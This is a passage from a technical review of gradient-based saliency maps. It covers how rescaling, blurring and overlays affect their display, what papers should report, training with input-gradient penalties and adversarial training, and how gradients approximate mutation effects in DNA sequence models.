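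Scaling a signed map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 can change the shade that represents a derivative of zero. In a map that runs from −1 to 3, zero becomes 0.25, and in one that runs from −3 to 1, it becomes 0.75. Pixels that don't affect the score are therefore dark grey in the first picture and light grey in the second. Dividing by the largest magnitude instead keeps zero in the middle of a two-colour scale.

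Tětková and colleagues recommend using one scale for a whole set of images, set by the 99th percentile of all values in the set. If the overall maximum were used instead, a single outlier would darken every map. With a common scale, a faint map indicates small derivatives, though some maps may be too faint to read. *Global Saliency* (2019) measures how much networks rely on irrelevant marks in a data set. One of its measures counts how many of the most salient few per cent of each image's pixels lie on the mark. Rescaling a map does not change this count, because the order of the pixels stays the same.

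Scaling a map doesn't change the rank order of its pixels, so it has no effect on tests that insert or delete pixels in that order, as long as each map is tested alone. Scaling does matter when researchers average maps from several methods, because a method with large values then dominates the average. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) compared several ways to put maps on a common scale before averaging them. Linear scaling gave the best score for inserting pixels, while dividing by the sum of absolute values or by the Euclidean length gave the best score for deleting them. Subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation came close to the best score on both tests.

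### Blur, colour and overlay

Unlike scaling, blurring can change how pixels rank by brightness. The CLEVR-XAI study blurred its overlays with a Gaussian whose standard deviation σ was 0.02 times the image size, or about 2.6 pixels for its 128 by 128 images. At this width, an isolated bright pixel keeps only about 2.4% of its brightness, a fraction of 1/(2πσ²), while the centre of a solid patch 20 pixels wide keeps nearly all of it. Blurring therefore removes scattered specks whether or not the network depends on them. As reported earlier, it also raises some benchmark scores without adding any information about the network.

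The result also depends on whether blurring comes before or after taking absolute values. Where neighbouring derivatives alternate between 1 and −1, blurring first gives nearly zero and leaves the area black, while taking absolute values first gives 1 and makes it white.

There is no standard colour scale for saliency maps. *SmoothGrad* draws its class differences in blue for negative values, grey for zero and red for positive values. Tětková and colleagues use red for negative, white for zero and green for positive, so red has opposite meanings in the two papers. Scales with many hues also show a sharp border wherever the hue changes, even if the values rise smoothly there.

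An overlay mixes the map with the photograph. If the two are weighted equally, a pixel with a photograph brightness of 0.9 and a saliency of 0.2 appears at 0.55, while a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 and a saliency of 0.8 appears at 0.45, so the less salient pixel looks brighter. Edges in the photograph also show through and can be mistaken for edges in the map, much as they can after multiplication by the input. Colouring the map reduces the confusion in brightness, but printing the map alone beside the overlay is safest, as the CLEVR-XAI study does.

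### What a published map has to state

Naming the method and the software is not enough to reproduce a picture. Tětková and colleagues computed their gradients with the Captum library, and the plain gradient's scores of 0.697 and 0.304 came from the same derivatives. Defaults can also differ from the published description, as with the SmoothGrad code that averaged squared gradients. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, built around five mathematical choices such as the reference input and the neighbourhood of the input. Those five choices define the numbers but not how to turn them into a picture. For a gradient map, a caption or appendix should give:

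- the network, the class and the output differentiated (logit, probability or log-probability);
- the input coding, because dividing a colour channel by 0.2 before it enters the network makes the derivative for the raw pixel value five times the one for the network's input;
- any change to the backward pass, any averaging over noise or crops, and any multiplication by the input;
- the treatment of signs and colour channels, in the order applied;
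- the percentiles used as cap and floor, and whether they come from one map or a whole set;
- the width of any blur, and whether it came before or after the absolute values;
- a colour bar with numbers, and the weight of the photograph in any overlay;
- how the example images were chosen.

The CLEVR-XAI study is a good model for reporting most of these choices. It states its colour scales, blur width and scaling, and it always explains the predicted class. A program picked the examples with the highest predicted probabilities, which prevents hand-picking but favours confident predictions. Publishing the unprocessed array is even better because readers can then redraw the map with other settings.

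A paper that ranks methods should report whether the ranking holds under a different channel reduction. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) partly does this by giving its CLEVR-XAI results for two reductions, one based on squared positive values and one on the largest magnitude.

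## What happens when input gradients are penalised during training?

A penalty on input gradients changes the weights a network learns, so its saliency map changes even when it is computed and drawn the same way. Researchers penalise the gradients of chosen features to stop a network from relying on those features. They also penalise the gradients of all features to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which often makes its maps cleaner.

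### Right for the right reasons

Training data often allow several rules that classify nearly every example correctly, and some of these rules fail when conditions change. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a way for a person who knows which features are misleading to pass this knowledge to a network. The person fills in an annotation mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

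Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk · log P_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log P_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual classification loss, in which y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second squares the gradient at every marked feature, and the third is an ordinary penalty on the weights θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

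The second term uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. Ross and colleagues found this slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. The sum may also make it harder for a network to shrink the gradient just by becoming more confident. In the two-class case, if z is the difference between the two scores and p is the probability of the first class, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) · ∂z/∂x, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. The gradient of the sum is (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x, which keeps nearly its full size when p is close to 0 or 1 but vanishes at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided.

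The best-known test is Decoy-MNIST, for which Ross and colleagues added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so it revealed the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. A small fully connected network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the mask marked the squares, so that input gradients there were penalised, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching the same network on ordinary MNIST.

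A second experiment combined measurements of iris flowers with unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they penalised the input gradients for the flower measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements.

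Not every training example needs a mask. In an artificial data set of 5 by 5 pixel images, two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the other class met neither condition. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising input gradients at the corners, with masks for about 5% of the images, made them learn the top-row rule instead. As few as 50 masks, or 0.2% of the images, were enough when every training batch included examples with masks.

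The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose, because a network that relies on a misleading feature in the training data also scores well on a validation set with the same feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the gradient penalty are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the labels hardly affect training and the network's predictions are random.

### Double backpropagation

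Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training needs mixed second derivatives. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique for computing them, double backpropagation, and showed in 1992 that penalising input gradients can help a network generalise. Their penalty corresponds to a mask that marks every input feature. According to Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), Drucker and LeCun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer.

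Software now differentiates the penalty automatically for deeper networks. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes, the program records the first backward pass as a computation, reduces the resulting input gradient to a single number, and runs a second backward pass through the record. It never builds the full table of second derivatives, which would have 30 billion entries for a million weights and 30,000 input values.

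The two-unit network from the first section shows what the second pass does:

S = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

At (4, 1), the derivative for x₂ is 3 · 1 + (−2) · (−3) = 9, so a squared penalty on x₂ is 81. The derivatives of this penalty are:

| Weight | Value | Derivative of the penalty | Value after a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit's weight for x₂ | 1 | 2 · 9 · 3 = 54 | 0.46 |
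| Second unit's weight for x₂ | −3 | 2 · 9 · (−2) = −36 | −2.64 |
| First unit's output weight | 3 | 2 · 9 · 1 = 18 | 2.82 |
| Second unit's output weight | −2 | 2 · 9 · (−3) = −54 | −1.46 |

After one step, the derivative for x₂ is 2.82 · 0.46 + 1.46 · 2.64 ≈ 5.2.

The biases don't appear in this calculation. They affect the gradient of a score only by switching ReLUs on or off, and a tiny change in a bias almost never does that. A penalty on the score's gradient therefore sends no training signal to the biases. For the same reason, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* points out, penalising the gradient at a hidden layer doesn't train the layers below it if the layers above use ReLUs. (Ross and colleagues' penalty does reach the biases, because the log-probabilities depend on the scores themselves.)

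### Several models from one data set

Sometimes nobody knows which features are misleading. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. In each training example, mark the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

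An expert then inspects the networks and chooses one. On the artificial colour images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because no rule was left. On Decoy-MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. Sometimes the last networks in the series went back to using the squares.

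The procedure penalises whatever the previous network relied on, whether good or bad. It worked quickly on Decoy-MNIST because the first network had learned the decoy. If it had learned the digits instead, the penalty would have pushed the second network towards the decoy.

### A small gradient does not mean an unused feature

The penalty rests on the assumption that a network doesn't use a feature if its gradient there is small. Saturation breaks this assumption. Suppose a decoy d is −1 in every training example of one class and 2 in every example of the other, and the network computes

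f = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1).

This function is 0 below d = 0, rises to 1 at d = 1 and stays there. Its slope is zero at both d = −1 and d = 2, so the penalty is zero for every training example, even though d alone determines the output. The network can therefore keep using the decoy without being penalised.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues found a similar failure in a trained network (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023). Their data had two features, and they penalised the gradient with respect to the second. That gradient was nearly zero at all the training points, but the decision boundary curved between them, so the prediction still depended on the second feature. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary.

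They also analysed the problem for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They proved that even if the derivative is zero at every training point, changing the irrelevant feature can change the output by an amount that grows with the size of that change. Only very smooth functions avoid this, and forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce accuracy on the features that should matter.

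The absolute size of a gradient is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on part of an image. Halving all of a network's class scores halves its input gradients without changing any predicted class. Heo and colleagues measured the gradients of networks trained on a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and can swap places with the digit. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient in the digit half. A network trained on altered inputs instead had a much larger decoy gradient, 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient in its digit half.

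If a decoy looks dark in a penalised network's saliency map, that is weak evidence that the network ignores it, because the gradient penalty directly trained the map to be dark there. A better check is to change the decoy and see whether the prediction changes. Ross and colleagues did this by randomising the shades in their test images.

### Training on altered inputs

Training can include the same check. In the example above, replacing d = 2 with d = −1 while keeping the label would raise the loss. Heo and colleagues tried three ways to alter the marked features within a limit. The first adds random noise, and the second searches for the change that raises the loss most. The third computes a guaranteed range for each class score over all allowed changes, then trains on the least favourable combination of scores.

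They compared these methods with the gradient penalty and with a rival penalty from *Interpretations are useful* (2019). The rival also adds an explanation error to the loss, but it measures the contribution of the marked features by contextual decomposition, a method that splits a network's output into the part due to chosen features and the rest. Besides the harder Decoy-MNIST, the tests used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where ordinary networks rely on the background, and photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the worst group of images:

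| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% / 10.5% | 71.3% / 54.8% | 77.3% / 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% / 46.2% | 72.4% / 68.2% | 76.4% / 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5% / 10.0% | 67.9% / 54.2% | 73.4% / 60.9% |
| Random noise | 29.5% / 19.5% | 76.3% / 64.5% | 77.1% / 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 67.6% / 51.4% | 79.8% / 78.5% | 78.7% / 64.4% |
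| Guaranteed range | 68.1% / 47.6% | 76.6% / 73.8% | 75.1% / 64.2% |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 96.9% / 95.8% | 79.4% / 76.7% | 79.6% / 67.5% |

On the photographs, searching for the worst change clearly outperformed the gradient penalty. On Decoy-MNIST, neither method worked well alone, but combining them nearly solved the task. The poor results for contextual decomposition are less conclusive, because Heo and colleagues used a different network and a different version of Decoy-MNIST than the original paper did.

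Altering inputs works less well when many features are irrelevant. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the target exactly in the training data, while the one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues calculated that when random noise is added to the irrelevant features, a linear model gives each of them a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 100, ten irrelevant features have a combined weight of only 0.09, but 900 of them have a combined weight of 0.9. Averaging many noisy copies of the target cancels the noise, so the model can still predict the target from them, and the decoy half of an image contains hundreds of such copies.

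The gradient penalty had a serious drawback on skin lesions that the averages don't show. It lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%, while raising accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%. The combined method was more accurate than the gradient penalty on both groups, with 70.4% on cancerous images and 69.6% on non-cancerous images without a patch, but it still missed more cancers than the ordinary network.

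### Penalties on every pixel

If the mask marks every feature, the penalty no longer depends on knowing which features are misleading. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used this form of the penalty to defend networks against adversarial images. The penalised networks resisted images designed to fool other networks, and their input gradients were easier to interpret. Ross explains the connection in his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018). Many attacks use the input gradient to decide how to change an image, so a smoother gradient with fewer extreme values should both hinder the attack and produce a clearer map. In the 2017 paper's experiment with human subjects, participants judged how reasonable the networks' mistakes on adversarial images were, not whether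 the maps explained the predictions.

Adversarial training has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave almost linearly. The earlier first-order estimate of how far an attacker can move a score also applies to the loss L. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the worst-case loss near an image x is about

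L(x) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute loss gradients.

A sum of absolute values favours sparse gradients, in which a few values are large and most are close to zero. Suppose a signal s appears in two pixels as x₁ = 2s and x₂ = s, and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to equal 2s. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 will do:

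| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

The sum of absolute values is smallest for (1, 0), which ignores the second pixel, while the sum of squares is smallest for (0.8, 0.4), which uses both. If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel, the extra term in the loss is ε times the square root of the sum of squares, so it favours (0.8, 0.4).

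### How sparse are the maps?

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) showed theoretically that adversarial training with a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel tends to produce sparse integrated gradients in one-layer networks, and found the same effect in convolutional networks. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, in the limit as the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow and ε shrinks, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain loss functions.

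They measured sparsity on the Hoyer scale. For a gradient g with d values, it is

(√d − Σᵢ |gᵢ| / √(Σᵢ gᵢ²)) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 if all values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. For networks that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.12 with ordinary training, 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant. These numbers need a comparison, because 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution, as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains, would score about 0.21. The increase agrees with the theory, but a score of 0.20 doesn't show that a map has any meaningful structure.

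The control experiments are stronger evidence for the explanation. In a ResNet-18, sparsity rose with ε when the limit applied to each pixel, but not when it applied to Euclidean length. Changing the weight penalty hardly affected sparsity. Few gradient values were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means most were very small.

Lunk and colleagues also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The ordinary network's maps looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' maps were sparser and more structured, even though the photograph contained neither object. A clear map for a class is therefore not evidence that the image contains that class.

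### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 2026) tested whether adversarial training also makes maps more stable. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. When they added noise that didn't change the prediction, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks' maps did worse on relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits.

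To improve this second score, they added a smoothing block after the first block of layers. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. The next table shows the results for plain gradient maps under ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. The Gini index also measures sparsity, on a scale from 0 to 1. For output stability, lower values are better.

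| Data set | Test accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Smoothing kept most of the sparsity but only partly restored output stability, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. The decline in output stability may also come partly from how it is measured. The measure divides each change in the map by the original value, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2, and sparse maps contain many tiny values. It also divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training makes smaller.

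### A better explanation, or a different network?

In the two-pixel example, the weights (1, 0) give a simpler map than (0.8, 0.4) only because they belong to a model that ignores the second pixel.

Real networks also learn different features under adversarial training. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ResNet-18 networks on photographs whose textures they had replaced while keeping the overall shapes. To check whether lower accuracy alone could explain the difference, they included an underfitted network with ordinary training. The accuracy on altered images counts only photographs that the network had classified correctly in their original form:

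| Network | Caltech-256, original / altered | Tiny ImageNet, original / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32% / 16.83% | 72.02% / 7.25% |
| Underfitted | 69.04% / 9.75% | 60.35% / 7.16% |
| Adversarial, weakest attack | 79.11% / 22.07% | 69.42% / 18.31% |
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 66.41% / 19.75% | 54.42% / 18.81% |

The adversarially trained networks did better on the altered images, which suggests that they relied more on shape and less on texture. Their maps also followed the outlines of objects more closely. At least part of the improvement in the maps therefore reflects a real change in which features the networks use.

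The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Zhang and Zhu's networks lost about 3 to 4 percentage points with the weakest attack and about 17 with the strongest. Lunk and colleagues likewise found that training with a small ε made gradients sparser with little loss of accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues' results on ImageNette were much less favourable, as accuracy fell by 25.5 points while the Gini index rose by only 0.02.

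Sparser maps don't necessarily rank pixels better. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measured how far performance fell. Higher scores are better. For plain gradients, the scores with ordinary and adversarial training were 0.22 and 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 in both cases on ImageNette. Adding smoothing raised the ImageNette score to 0.19 but made little difference on the other two data sets.

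People nevertheless preferred the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision maps of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, without revealing which network had produced them. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification:

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest |
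|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The study didn't test whether the maps helped the students predict what a network would do or notice its mistakes. On ordinary test images from these two data sets, the networks whose maps the students trusted most made about twice as many errors as those whose maps they trusted least.

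## What does a gradient mean when the input is a DNA letter or a word?

DNA letters and words can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. But a network receives them as numbers, so its output still has derivatives with respect to those numbers. Each derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, which would produce an input that never occurs, such as a DNA position that is 99% A and 1% C. Researchers therefore use the derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing one whole symbol with another, treating the output as a linear function of the input.

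### What the models predict and what biologists look for

DNA is written in four letters, A, C, G and T. One-hot encoding turns each letter into four numbers, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A sequence of 200 letters becomes a table of 200 rows with a single 1 in each row.

Sequence-to-function models take such a table and predict what a laboratory would measure for that stretch of DNA. The measurements include which proteins bind to the DNA, how accessible it is inside the cell, and how active its genes are (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*). Much of this depends on transcription factors, proteins that control genes by attaching to short recurring patterns called motifs. AP-1 proteins, for example, attach to TGAGTCA and similar sequences. Biologists use saliency maps to find the motifs a model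 relies on and to predict which mutations would change a gene's activity. They often draw the map as a sequence logo, in which the height of each letter shows its score.

In silico mutagenesis is slower but needs no gradient. It replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and runs the model on every altered sequence. *Basset* (2016) used it on a model of DNA accessibility and gave each position a loss score for the largest fall in the prediction and a gain score for the largest rise. High loss scores mark letters in working motifs. A sequence of L letters takes 3L runs, and Nair, Shrikumar and colleagues (2022) name this run time as the method's main drawback in *fastISM*.

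The gradient gives an estimate of all 3L results from a single backward pass. Let G_A and G_C be the derivatives for A and C at one position. Replacing A with C lowers the first number from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1, so to first order the output changes by

G_C − G_A.

This can go wrong even for a single motif. Let z be the number of letters that match a four-letter motif, and let the output be 2 · ReLU(z − 3.5). With a full match, the output is 1. Each matching letter has a derivative of 2 and every other letter has 0, so the gradient predicts that one mutation lowers the output by 2, but it actually falls by 1. With three matches, the output and all its derivatives are zero, even though correcting the fourth letter would raise the output to 1.

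### The direction that no sequence can take

The four numbers at each position always add up to 1, so every real sequence satisfies

x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1.

This equation describes a plane, and the part of it without negative values is a simplex. Training and test sequences all lie on it. Now take a trained network and add the term

c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to its output. The bracket is zero for every sequence, so all predictions stay the same whatever c is. But all four derivatives at that position rise by c.

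Ordinary networks can contain such terms. Adding c to a first-layer unit's four weights for one position, and subtracting c from its bias, leaves the unit's sum unchanged for every sequence. Every value of c therefore fits the data equally well, and the value a network ends up with depends partly on its random initial weights. Srinivas and Fleuret found that adding a shared term to all the logits similarly changes the gradient but not the probabilities.

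Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient that points off the plane. The direction at right angles to the plane is n = ½ · (1, 1, 1, 1), and the gradient's component along it is

(G · n) n = (μ, μ, μ, μ),

where μ is the mean of the four derivatives. The correction therefore subtracts μ from each of them. In the following example, μ is 0.6:

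| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The predicted effect of changing A to C is −0.4 both before the correction (0.5 − 0.9) and after it (−0.1 − 0.3), because μ cancels in the difference. Predicted mutation effects therefore never need the correction. Gradient times input does, because it keeps only the derivative for the letter that is present. If that letter is A, the correction lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3. If c had been lower by 1, the uncorrected score would have been −0.1, and A would have seemed to lower the output even though it is the best of the four letters.

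Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that the corrected score estimates how much better the current letter is than one drawn at random from the four. The predicted changes from A to C, G and T are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, and keeping A changes nothing. The average of the four is −0.3, so A scores 0.3. Biologists centre the results of in silico mutagenesis in the same way, so the corrected gradient estimates the map they would get from trying every mutation.

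The correction is also equivalent to choosing a reference input. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the letter and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 again. Plain gradient times input uses (0, 0, 0, 0) as its reference, which lies off the plane and doesn't represent any mixture of letters.

### Tests of the correction

Majdandzic and colleagues first tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters with known motif positions. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs drawn from those of five transcription factors. The negative sequences drew their motifs from a pool that also included 100 others. The researchers trained four types of convolutional network 50 times each and compared the saliency maps with the known positions, using three measures of similarity. The correction consistently improved the maps on all three measures. It also helped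 integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which evaluates the network at noisy inputs off the plane.

The size of the gain is less clear. The 2023 paper calls it substantial, while an earlier workshop paper, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), calls it "quite modest, though very consistent". At each position, the correction can raise the cosine similarity with the true motif by at most 1 − cos α, where α is the angle between the gradient and the plane. In the 2021 tests, the angles at motif positions had a standard deviation of about 25°, and at 25° the limit is only 0.09. The gradient in the table above has an angle of about 73°, where the limit is 0.70.

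Large angles are a minority, but nearly every map contains some. In the 2023 tests, the shares were:

| Angle larger than | Share of positions in a map |
|---|---|
| 30° | about 20–40% |
| 45° | about 10–20% |
| 60° | about 5–15% |

The angles varied more at background positions than inside motifs, so off-plane noise is more likely to make a meaningless letter look important than to hide a motif. Larger random initial weights also produced larger off-plane components, as expected if training does not determine them.

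Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on real data from ten experiments on where transcription factors bind in a human cell line. Nobody knows the correct map for such data, so they used the average map from 50 networks as a stand-in. The correction brought individual maps closer to this average where the angles were large. But averaging 50 networks shrinks any component that varies randomly between them to about a seventh of its size. The test is therefore good evidence that the off-plane part is random, but weaker evidence that the corrected map shows the right biology.

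They also tried the correction on published models, including Basset and DeepSTARR, which predicts how strongly a piece of DNA activates genes. They judged the sequence logos by eye, and for these two models they chose examples that had large angles and showed convincing motifs after the correction, so the pictures illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is. The paper also states that the correction can't remove other kinds of noise and that its effect is sometimes slight even at large angles. It recommends always using the correction because it takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse.

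### Comparison with trying every mutation

In silico mutagenesis measures the changes in prediction that the gradient only estimates, so it tests the gradient better than a comparison by eye. Sasse and colleagues used a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 81 types of mouse immune cell from 251 DNA letters. Across 9,158 regions not used in training, the estimated and actual changes in prediction had an average correlation of 0.7. The estimate also matched the actual changes better than the uncorrected gradient did.

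When Sasse and colleagues retrained the network from different random weights, the in silico mutagenesis results of two networks had an average correlation of only 0.58. They conclude that the gradient's errors are within the uncertainty of such models. That is reasonable for a biologist who would accept the answer of any of the retrained networks. But for someone who wants to explain one particular network, a gradient estimate that has a correlation of 0.7 with the network's responses accounts for only about half of their variation.

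The gradient saves a great deal of time on long sequences. These are the run times for ten sequences:

| Letters per sequence | Every mutation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 s | 0.13 s |
| 1,000 | 22.41 s | 0.15 s |
| 5,000 | 238.41 s | 0.23 s |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 s | 0.75 s |

Better models can have less informative gradients. During training, the agreement between gradient and mutagenesis peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data, but fell to 0.71 after eleven, when the network's predictions were best. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple additive effects and later learns interactions between letters, which a linear estimate can't capture. They suggest that a large gap between the two methods could help find sequences with strong interactions.

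*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) compares two networks of the same design that classify RNA molecules by whether they encode a protein. One outputs only this classification, while the other also outputs the protein's sequence. The second network classified more accurately, and its in silico mutagenesis results were more stable under retraining, with a median correlation of 0.857 against 0.526. But its gradients were much worse at predicting mutation effects, and even the best of several gradient methods on this network did substantially worse than the worst of them on the classification-only network.

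Averages over many molecules were more reliable than single maps. For the second network, position-by-position averages from the best gradient method correlated with those from mutagenesis at 0.830 for coding RNA and 0.969 for noncoding RNA. The paper advises anyone who uses gradients on such sequences to check them against direct mutations first.

Direct mutations can miss redundant features, as in the muzzle-and-tail example. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one is enough, destroying either copy alone barely changes the model's output. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient shares this weakness, which DeepLIFT can avoid.

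### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of measurements. Testing all three substitutions at every letter of one input would take three million runs, so users test only the part they care about. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) used AlphaGenome to run in silico mutagenesis on a 170-letter window around each genetic variant, which takes 510 substitutions per window.

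A second reason to prefer mutations is that a gradient needs a single output number, which is the reason *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) gives for altering sequences directly. Its model predicts activity in many small sections, or bins, along the DNA. If a letter raises the output by 2 in one bin and lowers it by 2 in the next, the gradient of the sum is zero, although the letter matters in both. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. Nagai and colleagues likewise warn that the method used to reduce a predicted profile to a single number can strongly affect the map.

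Plain gradients are still used for smaller models. *Predictive modeling of gene expression and localization of DNA binding site* (2026) trains networks to sort variants of a control sequence into three levels of gene activity, then differentiates the loss with respect to the sequence to locate binding sites. In *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework* (2020), guided backpropagation produced worse maps than DeepLIFT when both were multiplied by the input.

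Recent reviews are cautious about gradients. *Transformer models in genomics* (2026) considers in silico mutagenesis closest to what experimenters mean by the effect of a variant. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* (2026) notes that gradients may be uninformative in saturated regions and that maps can differ between retrained models with similar accuracy. Nagai and colleagues attribute part of this instability to the training objective, which rewards accurate predictions but not a function that is smooth between sequences.

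A map that accurately describes the model can still be wrong about the cell. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* (2026) compared the effects of mutations predicted by in silico mutagenesis with measured effects in a promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The rank correlation was 0.843 for 264 substitutions in one control region and 0.675 for 78 in another. The training library varied mostly in these regions, so the agreement may well be lower elsewhere.

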